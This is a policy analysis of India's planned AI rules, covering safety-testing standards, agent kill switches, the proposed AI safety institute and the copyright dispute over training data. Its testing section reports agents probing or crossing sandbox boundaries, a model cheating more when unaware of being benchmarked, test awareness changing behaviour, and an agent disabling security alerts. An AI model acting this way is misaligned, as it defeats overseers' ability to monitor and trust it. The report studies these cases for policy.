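A test of safeguards cannot sensibly require perfection, because UK AISI testers found a way around the protections of every system they tested, according to the UK government. But the time they needed to find a general method of bypassing a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. A realistic standard might require safeguards to withstand a set number of hours of expert attack.

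A regulator might set a maximum rate of unsafe behaviour for agents, but measuring a low rate takes many test runs. Nine failures in 43 runs is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate under those test conditions could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure, and about 3,000 to be as confident that it is below 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, an agent that handled a million tasks a day would behave unsafely in 1,000 of them.

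The score also depends on the instructions and on what testers count as a failure. Anthropic's Siren test gives Claude models routine tasks in isolated computer environments that researchers have deliberately weakened, with something useful left outside. Across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent models looked outside the boundary, or tried to cross it, 21–32% of the time. When the instructions described the boundary and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026)). Misuse of what lay outside was rarer, at 0.6–1.6% for the newest models, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). If a standard set a 5% limit on failures, the same model could fail if looking outside counted and pass if only misuse did. An Indian standard would therefore have to specify both the instructions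 and the definition of failure, or developers could choose whichever version let them pass.

A harder problem is that models often recognise a test and may behave differently because of it. In December 2026, the UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. In a small experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on one task, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57% to 53%. The post describes these results as very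 tentative.

A model can also look worse when it suspects a test. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real use of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, Infobae reported. This may be partly because models misjudged the test's purpose. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but the study suggests that a regulator could not correct for test awareness simply by lowering every score.

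Developers could at least report how much a model's awareness of being tested changes their results. Anthropic found that this awareness shaped a substantive choice by the model in 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says the company's report gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the UK AISI's testing, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

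Passing a safety test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in real use, and India would be wise to make a pass provisional. A developer could release a model to a limited group first, compare its behaviour there with the test results, and widen access if they match. Officials have already raised the option of restricting certain users, which would allow this kind of staged release.

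### Human control and stopping an agent

After release, companies often use one AI model to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that the features that make this possible are weakening, some faster than expected. Companies therefore also need a reliable way to stop an agent once something has gone wrong.

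Vaishnaw has called for such a mechanism. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing company AiEnsured, told NDTV that it involves blocking new tool calls (an agent's requests to other software), revoking the agent's access, cancelling its pending jobs and displaying the status of its actions.

Padmanabhuni wants companies to test their controls for stopping and restarting AI agents, both in the middle of a task and when one agent hands work to another. Suppose a company's agent is paying 200 suppliers, and after 80 payments an accountant notices that some of the money is going to a fraudster. Closing the chat window may not stop the payments, because the agent may have queued another 30 at the bank or handed some of the work to a second agent with its own password. The accountant has to cancel the queue, shut off both agents' access and see exactly which payments went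 through. The company still has to recover money from the first 80. When it restarts the agent, each payment needs a unique reference so that the agent does not pay an honest supplier twice.

An agent should not be able to disable the controls on it. One of OpenAI's internal agents turned off security alerts because it thought a user's request not to send Slack messages also applied to the monitoring system's notifications, Infobae reports. Anthropic warns developers in its documentation not to treat a model's behaviour as a security control, according to Exame. Limits on the files, websites and accounts an agent can reach are more reliable when the surrounding software enforces them. The consultancy EY's *Agentic AI governance* recommends lists of permitted tools and actions, extra approval for sensitive steps, a kill switch and a way to reverse changes.

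Officials are also considering human approval for sensitive actions. If an agent asks permission for every step, people soon approve requests without reading them. The accountant should probably approve large payments and payments to new suppliers, but not all 200 invoices. Deciding which actions need approval becomes harder as agents act more independently, and *Governing AI Agents*, a paper from IIT Madras, lists this problem as unresolved.

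An emergency order from the government would be much less precise than a company's own kill switch. If officials ordered a popular model offline because criminals were using it for fraud, hospitals and small businesses that relied on it would lose the service too. A power to suspend a single function would do less damage. Neither power would work well on every system. Socket AI designed EKA-1 to run even on "air-gapped" computers, which have no connection to outside networks. Nobody could switch off such a system remotely, so the government would have to order each operator to stop running it.

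### Small developers and too narrow a rule

A second official told NDTV that very broad requirements "could burden startups and researchers", while a narrow framework could leave serious risks unaddressed. The burden would fall hardest on small companies because much of the cost of an evaluation is fixed. An evaluation costing ₹50 lakh (₹5 million), for example, would take a quarter of the annual revenue of a start-up earning ₹2 crore, but would be negligible for a large American developer. The white paper's approach has a similar problem because, as AMLEGALS points out, smaller companies may lack the resources to build compliance into their systems.

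Uncertainty about standards adds to the cost of testing. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* reports slow progress in the EU on the technical standards that companies need to follow the AI Act. If India made testing compulsory before its standards were ready, a five-person company would have to guess what the law required, while large companies could hire lawyers to interpret it.

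But exempting small developers altogether would be a mistake. A small company can build a dangerous hacking tool by modifying someone else's model, and a start-up's faulty diagnostic tool can hurt as many patients as a large company's. A developer's small size is a good reason to make testing cheaper, but a poor guide to how risky its tools are. Padmanabhuni argues that requirements should "scale by risk, not the 'agent' label". Sagar Vishnoi of Future Shift Labs would require only basic transparency for drafting and scheduling tools, and treat agents that handle money or data as high-risk. He also wants the government to give small businesses a free playbook and checklist in Indian languages.

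The best compromise is probably to screen widely and reserve expensive tests for the few systems that need them. The developer of a general-purpose model could test it once for dangerous abilities and share the results with the businesses that build on it. A start-up that built a scan-reading tool on the model would then only have to test how well the tool reads scans. This would leave the largest costs with the companies most able to pay them, but it would depend on foreign developers' willingness to share their results.

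India could also accept some tests that developers have completed abroad. This would save money and make it less likely that companies delay new models in India, which relies heavily on foreign ones. It would make most sense for abilities that vary little between countries, such as finding flaws in widely used software. Foreign results would be less useful for everyday services, since Indians often use AI quite differently from people elsewhere, as an official told Business Standard in June. For example, a chatbot that refuses to help with fraud when asked in English might still help when asked in Tamil.

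## The proposed AI safety institute

India would need a body to run these tests and judge the results that foreign developers supply. The government has had one in mind since 2024, but official statements conflict on whether it exists. Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, yet in November 2026 officials told NDTV that the government was considering an AI safety institute. India has a plan for the institute and a research programme connected to it, but the government does not seem to have formally set it up.

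### What exists so far

On 7 October 2024, MeitY consulted companies, universities and civil society groups about setting up an institute. The institute would identify harms and help set standards, but it would not be a regulator and none of its frameworks would be binding, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt mulls setting up Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. That December, a member of the upper house asked whether the institute would be an adviser rather than a regulator, and whether the government had decided how to select the institute's members. The written reply, MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), answered neither question.

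The January 2025 announcement put the institute under the IndiaAI Mission's Safe and Trusted AI programme. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke design, in which universities, research institutions and private companies join a central hub and take on projects. IndiaAI, which runs the Mission, is a division within MeitY.

The programme's 13 projects are weak evidence that the institute exists, because IndiaAI had chosen the first eight by December 2024, before Vaishnaw announced the institute. One of the eight, at IIT Jodhpur, studies how to make a trained model forget particular data. Another, by Civic Data Labs, is an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms. Judging by their titles, the eight deal mainly with bias, privacy and transparency rather than dangerous abilities such as hacking. A second round attracted more than 400 proposals and added five projects,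 according to the Press Information Bureau (2025).

Some official publications described the institute as further along than it was. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* called it "recently established" in November 2025, and New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described it in March as already at work. Yet the government's February explainer on the guidelines had listed it among the new institutions that the guidelines recommended establishing.

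Job advertisements are better evidence, because they list the work still to do. In May 2026 IndiaAI's *Director* (2026) invited applications for a director on contract to finalise the institute's scope, get the hub-and-spoke model working and recruit a team. In September IndiaAI's *General Manager* (2026) sought a manager to support the institute's "establishment and build-out", including its institutional design. IndiaAI does not appear to have announced a director. On 7 October the Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said it would add to the 13 projects after the institute was formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The officials who spoke to NDTV in November were probably referring to that formal step, though they may have meant a larger body.

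The government does not appear to have published a separate budget for the institute. The Mission's original budget of ₹10,372 crore allocated ₹20.46 crore, about 0.2%, to the whole Safe and Trusted AI programme. It allocated ₹4,563 crore to computing capacity, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). A lack of money does not fully explain the delay, since the Mission had spent only 32% of its 2025–26 funds three-quarters of the way through the year. Money may be tighter now, as the finance ministry approved only half of what MeitY requested for the Mission in 2026–27, according to Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Misses Fellowship Targets and Faces Budget Cuts, Reveals Parliamentary Panel* (2026).

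### What the institute would do

The Governance Guidelines recommend that the institute test AI systems, draft standards and advise policymakers. For example, if health workers in Odisha started asking a foreign company's chatbot about children's fevers, the institute could work with doctors to write several hundred questions in Odia and English. It would run both sets to check whether the chatbot missed danger signs more often in Odia. It could send the results to the developer and the health ministry, and share the method with institutes abroad that have the same concern about other languages. It could not order the company to fix or withdraw the chatbot, because the guidelines leave enforcement to sector regulators.

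The institute would also explain how existing laws apply to AI, train officials, supply risk assessments to the AIGEG and the TPEC, and represent India in the international network of AI safety institutes.

Some of this work overlaps with CERT-In's. CERT-In's November 2026 audit guidelines sort AI systems into four tiers, from low to critical. They bind only auditors approved by CERT-In, according to Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI*, but they cover technical testing and human oversight as well as security. Without an agreed division of labour, a hospital could face different tests from two government bodies for the same scan-reading tool. One possible division is for CERT-In's auditors to check how well the hospital protects the tool from intruders, and for the institute to set the test for how often the tool misses tumours.

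### The incident database

The Governance Guidelines also proposed a national database of AI incidents, so that policymakers could see which harms occur in India. The database would be federated, meaning that sector regulators and other authorised bodies would keep their own databases in a common format and the national system would search them all. If a bank reported that its chatbot had quoted the wrong loan terms, an analyst could check whether an insurer had reported the same fault in the same underlying model.

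The guidelines do not say who would run the incident database. CeRAI, a research centre at IIT Madras, has proposed a dedicated authority. The institute is another candidate, because incident reports would help it decide what to test. The government has also been preparing AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure such as telecoms and power, according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*. These also include a central database, and the government will need to connect the two databases if it builds both.

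CERT-In already requires security incidents to be reported within six hours. If an AI tool misses a tumour, there may be no security breach, so CERT-In might never learn of the failure. The new database would accept such cases, and reports to it would be confidential and carry no penalty.

That promise may not be enough, because a hospital that expects a patient to sue has good reason to stay silent unless the law also limits the use of its report in court. Such a limit could deprive the patient of evidence. The database would be more useful for discovering kinds of failure than for measuring how common they are, since a hospital that reports ten errors may just be more careful than one that reports none. The committee also wanted the database to include classified intelligence on AI-enabled attacks, which would have to be kept apart from the records that hospitals and researchers can see.

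### Money, staff and access to models

In a 2026 Hindustan Times article, Rudra Chaudhuri of the Observer Research Foundation think tank calls the UK AISI probably the most capable institute of its kind in the world. It started in 2023 with £100 million (about ₹1,100 crore at a 2024 exchange rate), more than fifty times the original budget of India's Safe and Trusted AI programme. By 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has gained early access to models through agreements with developers, not through a legal power to demand it.

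Canada is a more realistic comparison for India. It launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of the UK institute's annual funding. Much of the money supports outside researchers, as India's hub-and-spoke design would. An institute of that size can fund useful research and share tests with partners, but it cannot thoroughly evaluate every important model soon after release. India's institute would probably do best to focus on what foreign institutes are least likely to test, such as performance in Indian languages and in Indian clinics, and to rely on partners for much of the rest.

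Computing power is likely to be the easiest part. Financial Express reports that the IndiaAI Mission had arranged access to more than 45,000 GPUs by June 2026. The institute would need only a small share of them, mainly to test models it can download, including those built in India. A closed model such as Claude normally runs on servers that the developer controls or rents, so the tester pays for use or receives free access.

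Staff are harder to find because people who can test frontier models can also work for the companies that build them. A director on a temporary contract may struggle to recruit them, especially before the institute's scope is settled.

The access testers need also depends on what they are testing. Anyone with a subscription can test how a released chatbot answers questions in Odia. To find out how well a model can hack, testers may need a version without its usual safeguards, since a refusal shows only that the safeguards worked that time. They may also need to read the model's reasoning, and to start weeks before release so that the developer has time to act on what they find.

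### The case for urgency

Chaudhuri gives four reasons to get the institute working soon. No Indian body is dedicated to independently testing the foreign and Indian models that reach Indian users. The armed forces are considering AI for uses from payroll to targeting, and should not rely on the seller's own tests. International standards are emerging from several places, including the US-led Pax Silica initiative, a United Nations dialogue, a Chinese-led organisation and the frontier companies. India will have little influence on them without evidence of its own. Finally, India could become the first trusted country in the Global South to set benchmarks for developing countries, but only if it acts before others do.

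The first reason is the most convincing, because the gap already affects people who use these models. The military argument supports independent testing, but perhaps not by this institute. Tests of a targeting system would involve secrets, which would be hard to protect in a body that works with private companies and shares results with foreign partners. The defence ministry might need its own testers, who could use the institute's methods. The arguments about standards and leadership depend on quality as well as speed, since a rushed institute with weak tests would earn little trust.

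Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, also complained in October that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date", according to Business Standard. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models.

Taken literally, this claim is too strong if safety includes unfair treatment. In 2024 researchers at IIT Bombay and elsewhere published IndiBias, a benchmark in English and Hindi. It includes pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention, such as a caste or religion, and tests whether a language model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version. In February 2026 the health ministry launched a benchmarking platform for health AI, according to Mint (2026). The Safe and Trusted AI projects also include tools for assessing fairness and testing governance, though a tool counts as a benchmark only if it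 has agreed tasks and scores.

Vatsa's complaint is more justified for the dangers that worry officials most, because none of these efforts measures whether a model can attack a power grid or whether an agent exceeds its authority. Vatsa also said that models do not use benchmarks developed independently in India. That is a different problem, since a good benchmark changes little if developers ignore it. Chaudhuri says India-first benchmarks are under way but will be only as useful as the institution that tests models against them. An institute that regularly published scores for popular models would give developers a reason to care about the results.

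### Access to restricted models

Officials also hope the institute will help India get access to models that developers have restricted. In July 2026 Business Standard reported that the AIGEG and the TPEC had suggested setting it up faster to speed up access to systems such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6. An unnamed official said a "government-controlled" institute with members from all areas would be better equipped to discuss access.

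Access to a model could mean permission to test it or to use it, for example to find flaws in old banking software before criminals do. An institute with secure computers and vetted staff could make a developer more willing to allow either. But even a well-run institute could not overrule a foreign government. It could not, for example, have lifted the restrictions that the United States placed on two Anthropic models in June.

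Cooperation can also happen outside the institute. Anthropic already works with CERT-In on cyber defence and runs hands-on workshops with it, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to launch frontier AI lab in India to support development goals*. If Indian banks urgently need a restricted model to find their own vulnerabilities, going through CERT-In may be quicker.

The two aims can also conflict. An institute that has to secure the next model for India may hesitate to publish a damaging report on the last one. The government could reduce this pressure by having CERT-In or MeitY negotiate over use, while the institute negotiates only for testing.

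The UK institute has found serious weaknesses in leading models through voluntary access. But the developer decides which version to share, when and for how long, and can refuse if it has something to hide. Developers would also have less reason at first to give India's institute early access, because it has no record of finding faults. A statute could require access for models above some threshold, but companies might then launch those models later in India or not at all. In the meantime, ministries and state-owned banks could make testing by the institute a condition of their contracts. This would not need a new Act, but it would cover only what the public sector buys.

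### Independence from the ministry and the companies

At the 2024 consultation, participants wanted the institute to have reasonable independence and suggested housing it in an academic institution such as an IIT, Hindustan Times reported. The plan announced three months later kept it within the IndiaAI Mission.

The UK institute is also part of a government department, so government control does not by itself prevent honest testing. But in India, the Mission pays for some of the models the institute would test. If EKA-1 gave dangerous medical advice in Hindi, the institute would have to report this failure in a model that its parent organisation had funded and MeitY had publicly unveiled. The director's job description requires reports to senior leadership and the "competent authority", but does not mention a right to publish findings that they dislike.

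Moving the institute to an IIT would help only partly. IITs in Jodhpur, Roorkee, Delhi and Dharwad already have projects under the programme, so an institute at one of them might have to judge its host's work. Private companies can also join the hub, and a company should not help design the test for its own product.

Who may publish the institute's test results probably matters more than where the institute is housed. The government could give the director a fixed term and the right to publish results without the ministry's approval, withholding only details that would help an attacker. It could also require staff and partners to declare their financial interests and stay out of tests that affect those interests. It could put most of these rules in the order that formally establishes the institute, without waiting for an AI law, although a later minister could change an order more easily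 than an Act.

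## Copyright in training data and in AI output

Officials told NDTV in November that the plan would support AI companies on intellectual property, but they did not explain how. These companies are mainly uncertain whether copyright law lets them train models on other people's articles, books, songs and pictures without paying, and whether it lets anyone own what the models produce. MeitY cannot settle either question on its own, because the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), part of the commerce ministry, is responsible for the Copyright Act, 1957.

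In February 2024 the commerce ministry considered existing law adequate. Under that law, developers needed permission to use copyrighted works commercially unless an exception in section 52 of the Copyright Act applied, according to *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critique of the ministry's later proposal. But in December 2025 a committee of the ministry's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) proposed replacing copyright owners' right to refuse with a right to royalties. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court went further in developers' favour, holding provisionally that OpenAI had not infringed copyright by storing a news agency's articles for training.

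### The DPIIT committee's proposal

DPIIT formed the committee in April 2025 and released its first working paper, which has no legal force, on 8 December. The committee proposed a mandatory blanket licence that would let developers train on all lawfully accessed copyrighted works "as a matter of right", according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. Developers could presumably use articles on open websites and books they had bought, but could not bypass a paywall. Copyright owners could not opt their works out of training, as Open Future's *India proposes "One Nation One License One Payment"* (2025) points out.

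Himani Pande, a senior DPIIT official, said that developers would start paying only once they commercialised their models, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. They would then pay a percentage of their annual revenue. A government-run committee would set the rate and review it every three years.

The money would go to a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT). According to *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, a response from the university-based Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation, CRCAT would pass the money to its member organisations, each responsible for one class of work, such as music or writing. Each organisation would pay the people who had registered works with it, including non-members. Developers would have to disclose information about their training data.

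The licence would also be retroactive. It would cover models that companies had already trained, and they would owe royalties for those too.

The committee did not fix a rate. The example below uses invented figures to show how the money might reach writers, starting with a rate of 1% and a developer that earns ₹1,000 crore (₹10 billion) a year.

| Step | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty paid to CRCAT | 1% of ₹1,000 crore | ₹10 crore |
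| Left after CRCAT's costs | Costs of 10% | ₹9 crore |
| Share for written works | 60% of the remainder | ₹5.4 crore |
| Left after the writers' organisation's costs | Costs of 10% | ₹4.86 crore |
| Payment for each registered work | Equal shares for 500,000 works | ₹97 |

A writer with five registered books would receive about ₹486 a year from this developer. If a hundred developers of the same size paid, the writer would receive about ₹48,600, a useful sum but not enough to live on. The total depends on developers' revenue, not on how many works they use, so each additional registration reduces everyone else's payment. An organisation could pay more for longer or more widely read works, but it would have to measure length or readership and justify the result to people who received less.

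Some authors might receive nothing because they never register. They may not have heard of the scheme, or may write in a language the organisation serves badly. Others might receive nothing because they have already signed their rights over to a publisher or employer, which would collect the money. Nobody would be paid for a model that earned no revenue, such as one a laboratory gave away. If a company used a free model to attract customers to its paid cloud service, the rules would have to specify whether the cloud revenue counted.

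### Objections from industry and creators

Nasscom, the software industry body, had representatives on the committee and dissented. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* reports that Nasscom wanted a text and data mining exception, which would let developers copy works for computer analysis without paying unless the owner had opted out. A newspaper, for example, could opt out by putting a machine-readable notice on its website, and crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) would have to respect it.

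The committee replied that a broad exception would undermine copyright and leave creators, especially smaller ones, with little control or compensation, according to BestMediaInfo's *Govt AI panel backs blanket copyright license and royalties for GenAI training*. This is a fair criticism of the opt-out, because a notice protects only the website that carries it. A news agency sells its stories to many websites, and a poet's readers repost poems on social media, so a developer could honour the original site's notice and still collect the same text elsewhere. But the committee's own scheme would give small creators even less control, since they could not refuse.

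The Shroff Centre also warned about the cost to Indian start-ups, because the proposal has no minimum revenue threshold. A start-up that earned ₹2 crore and lost ₹5 crore would still owe a royalty of ₹2 lakh at a rate of 1%. It could probably afford the royalty, but preparing the disclosures might cost more. The centre thinks it would be impractical, and perhaps impossible, for developers to separate copyrighted works from the rest of their training data. A threshold would spare the smallest companies the cost of both the royalty and the disclosures, and authors would lose very little money.

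The centre also objects to charging a percentage of global revenue. If a foreign company earned ₹1,00,000 crore (₹1 trillion) worldwide and ₹1,000 crore in India, a 1% royalty would equal its entire Indian revenue, and the company might leave India. A 1% royalty on Indian revenue would avoid this and raise ₹10 crore in this example.

Many creators wanted voluntary licensing, in which each owner decides whether to sell and at what price. The committee rejected both this and the free exception that industry wanted, according to the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). It wanted developers to have access to large quantities of data without negotiating with every owner. A large publisher has the most to lose from a compulsory rate because it can negotiate its own licence, while an individual author whom no developer would approach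 might gain a little.

The licence would also cover past training, but the requirement of lawful access would apply only to future training. A developer that had trained on pirated books could therefore get a licence for them by paying the royalty. The committee said courts could deal with past unlawful access. The Shroff Centre replied that judges would have to apply the amended law, under which the training would no longer be infringement. The centre seems right about this. It wants the lawful access requirement to apply to past training too.

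### What ANI accused OpenAI of

While the department was collecting comments, the Delhi High Court was hearing India's first major case on generative AI and copyright. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in November 2024. It wants the court to permanently stop OpenAI from using its work, order the company to delete stored copies, and award damages of ₹2 crore, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC's OpenAI-ANI ruling*. ANI also asked for an interim injunction to restrain OpenAI until the trial was over, which Justice Amit Bansal refused on 24 July 2026.

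The Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI OpCo LLC* (2026) separates the claim that OpenAI copied and stored ANI's reports to train its models from the claim that ChatGPT reproduces those reports in its answers.

How training works matters to both claims. The developer collects an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and filters it. Software then splits the text into tokens and gives each one a number. The model repeatedly predicts missing or following words, and the software compares these predictions with the original text and adjusts the model to improve them. The developer has a copy of the article at the start of this process. Whether the finished model still contains one is a technical question, and the answer can differ between articles.

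A chatbot can also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which it fetches a web page when the user asks a question and uses it to write the answer. An answer that closely follows a news report may therefore come from a page the system has just fetched rather than from its training data.

ANI's examples were weak because they relied on articles published after OpenAI had finished training the models, so the models could not have memorised them. In one example, a user asked for the latest updates from ANI, and ChatGPT replied with four short items, each crediting the agency. For an item about a metro project in Bangalore, ANI's headline and ChatGPT's sentence both mentioned the 44.65 km of track and the 31 stations but worded them differently. Copyright protects the way a reporter expresses facts, not the facts themselves. The judge compared the articles and answers as whole works and found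 no substantial similarity.

He also noted that ANI could not get ChatGPT to reproduce a substantial part of its articles, even with detailed, repeated prompts that included the word "exactly". The Delhi High Court contrasted this with GEMA v OpenAI, in which a Munich court held OpenAI liable because ChatGPT had repeatedly reproduced song lyrics word for word in response to ordinary prompts. Justice Bansal thought the threshold for similarity should be higher for news than for songs, since the main purpose of news is to report events. An Indian lyricist with evidence like GEMA's would therefore have a much better chance than ANI did.

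### Why the judge found training to be fair dealing

The training claim had the same problem with dates, and ANI offered no other examples of its reports being used in training. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, an analysis by an intellectual property firm, explains that the judge reached the legal question only because OpenAI admitted storing ANI's works at least temporarily.

Under section 14 of the Copyright Act, only the owner may reproduce a literary work, which includes "storing of it in any medium by electronic means". The two experts appointed by the court disagreed on what this meant. Arul George Scaria, a law professor, argued that storage was not infringement by itself and that OpenAI used the articles only to extract patterns of language. Adarsh Ramanujan, a lawyer, argued that even one temporary copy was enough, and that deleting it later changed nothing. The judge agreed with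 Ramanujan on this point, holding that storage is reproduction, however brief it is and whatever its purpose, so OpenAI needed an exception.

It relied on section 52(1)(a), which allows fair dealing with a work for "private or personal use, including research". Mondaq's *Fair Dealing In The Age Of AI* compares this with American law, where judges weigh several factors to decide whether any kind of use is fair. In India, even a reasonable use must fit one of the purposes listed in the Act. Justice Bansal therefore asked first whether training had a permitted purpose and then whether it was fair.

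ANI's main argument about the purpose of the use was that a company running a global commercial product was not engaged in private use. The judge replied that several other clauses of section 52 are expressly limited to non-commercial use and this one is not, which suggests that Parliament did not mean to exclude commercial users. He read "private" as covering a closed group or a company as well as an individual. He considered OpenAI's use private because only its models had access to the stored articles and no member of the public could read or download them. He also held that "research" need not be done by humans, since a court should read an old statute in light of new technology.

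*From CCH to ChatGPT* (Geist, 2026) traces much of this reasoning to a 2004 decision of Canada's Supreme Court, which treated fair dealing as a right of users and accepted that lawyers' research for profit could qualify. The Indian judge used the Canadian approach to read section 52 broadly, but he did not adopt the Canadian or American tests of fairness. He asked three questions of his own, drawing on the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty: whether OpenAI had used the articles only for training, whether this harmed ANI's business, and whether it served the public.

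He answered all three in OpenAI's favour. Nothing showed that the company had used the stored articles for anything else. ANI reports and sells news, while ChatGPT has many uses and answers questions about news with a summary and a link. ANI had no evidence of lost subscribers. The public benefits the judge counted included help with education, scientific research and translation, and tools for people with disabilities.

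The argument about commercial use is the most persuasive part of the judgment, because it rests on clear differences between clauses of the same Act. The argument about private use is weaker. Storing the copies does not compete with ANI's website, because nobody outside OpenAI can read them, but hundreds of millions of people use the product that OpenAI made from them. A court could reasonably decide that using a text to build something for the public is no longer private, even if the text itself is never released.

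### How far the ruling goes

Other developers could not assume the same result. The judge relied on a closed training process, articles that anyone could read for free, and the lack of proven harm to ANI. A developer that trained on textbooks from a pirate website and then sold a revision app that students bought instead of the books would struggle to argue the last two points. If it also sold the collection of texts to other companies, its use would no longer be private either. The Shroff Centre had already warned that a company that buys its data might be treated differently from one that collects its own, which would favour large developers.

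Lawyers disagree on how the order treats pirated material. According to SpicyIP's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026), the judge held that section 52(1)(a) does not require lawful access, because Parliament wrote that condition into some neighbouring clauses but not into this one. Intepat thinks the order leaves pirated and paywalled sources undecided. ANI had not accused OpenAI of using pirated copies or getting around a paywall, so the judge did not have to rule on either. Intepat's reading is the safer one for a developer to follow, because even if SpicyIP is right about the purpose test, a later court could still find that training on pirated books was unfair.

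The judge left several matters for trial, including whether OpenAI's models have memorised any of ANI's work and whether ANI owns the copyright in each article. He did not rule on whether answers based on retrieval infringe copyright as a category, because ANI had not argued that they do. This may become the more important question for news publishers. Retrieval lets a chatbot summarise this morning's news even if its model was trained long before, and a reader who gets a good summary may never visit the websites of ANI's customers.

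The court also had practical reasons for refusing an injunction. ANI could have blocked OpenAI's crawlers but had not, and OpenAI had since blocked ANI's website from its own systems. In October 2024 ANI had offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million, which suggested that money would adequately compensate ANI if it won. An injunction would affect millions of Indian users and could hold back Indian developers.

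The judge's provisional ruling lets OpenAI store ANI's articles without paying, whereas the DPIIT committee wanted all commercial developers to pay. He wrote that developing a large language model would be "economically unviable" if training required licences from multiple sources, according to Thyagarajan in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. But this argument applies better to voluntary licensing than to the committee's scheme, which would replace thousands of negotiations with one payment.

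The two approaches also differ on what a large publisher could earn. ANI's offer was worth about ₹63 crore at the time, about 13 times what the developer in the earlier example would pay all the writers combined. If ANI had to join the committee's scheme, it would probably receive much less than it asked for, but it currently receives nothing.

Parliament can still introduce a royalty, even if higher courts agree with the judge. The Shroff Centre notes that the amendment would then have to require payment even when a fair dealing defence succeeds. Otherwise, developers would rely on the defence and ignore the licence.

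### The appeals

ANI has appealed to a two-judge division bench of the same court. It argues that Indian law provides for fair dealing, not the broader American fair use, and that section 52 does not permit large-scale commercial exploitation in the name of private use or research (Mishra, 2026, *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling*). On 15 September the bench asked OpenAI to respond but declined to restrain it before hearing its side. ANI had asked the bench to at least continue an earlier arrangement, under which OpenAI undertook not to collect content from ANI's website while the application was pending (Hindustan Times, *Delhi HC declines to immediately restrain OpenAI from scraping ANI content*).

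OpenAI is challenging a different part of the order, in which Justice Bansal provisionally rejected its argument that Indian copyright law could not apply to training on servers in the United States. The judge reasoned that the process began when OpenAI accessed the articles from India, and that companies could otherwise escape Indian law by moving the last step abroad. In a filing of 21 November, OpenAI said the training claim concerned acts "occurring entirely outside the territory of India", according to Business Today's *OpenAI says Indian copyright law cannot govern overseas AI training*. ANI answers that training begins when OpenAI takes material from ANI's website in India.

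The bench was due to hear the dispute on 5 December, and news outlets had not reported an outcome by the next day.

OpenAI's challenge could matter more for government policy than ANI's. If OpenAI wins, a foreign developer that trains abroad will face little risk under Indian copyright law for the training itself, while an Indian start-up that trains in Bengaluru will still depend on the fair dealing exception. A royalty that applied only to training in India would add to the start-up's disadvantage, because it would charge the companies the government most wants to help. The Shroff Centre warned that developers would move their training abroad to avoid the royalty and keep selling to Indian customers. DPIIT could reduce this risk by linking the royalty to sales in India, wherever the model was trained, although foreign companies would probably challenge that as well.

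A victory for ANI would create a more immediate problem, because developers would need permission from copyright owners to train on their work, and the blanket licence meant to make this manageable does not exist. The companies whose models the government subsidises would be in the same position as OpenAI, but with less money for licences or lawyers.

### Who owns what an AI system produces

In 2026 the Copyright Office refused to register DABUS, an AI system built by the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler, as an author. Thaler has made similar attempts elsewhere. In the United States, a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that the author of a copyrighted work must be human.

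The Indian refusal fits the rest of the Copyright Act, which has many provisions that make sense only for people. For example, copyright in a book normally lasts for the author's lifetime plus 60 years, and DABUS has no lifetime. But the refusal leaves open whether a person can own work made with AI. Thaler was trying to have the machine named as author, and an application that named the person who used it would raise a different question.

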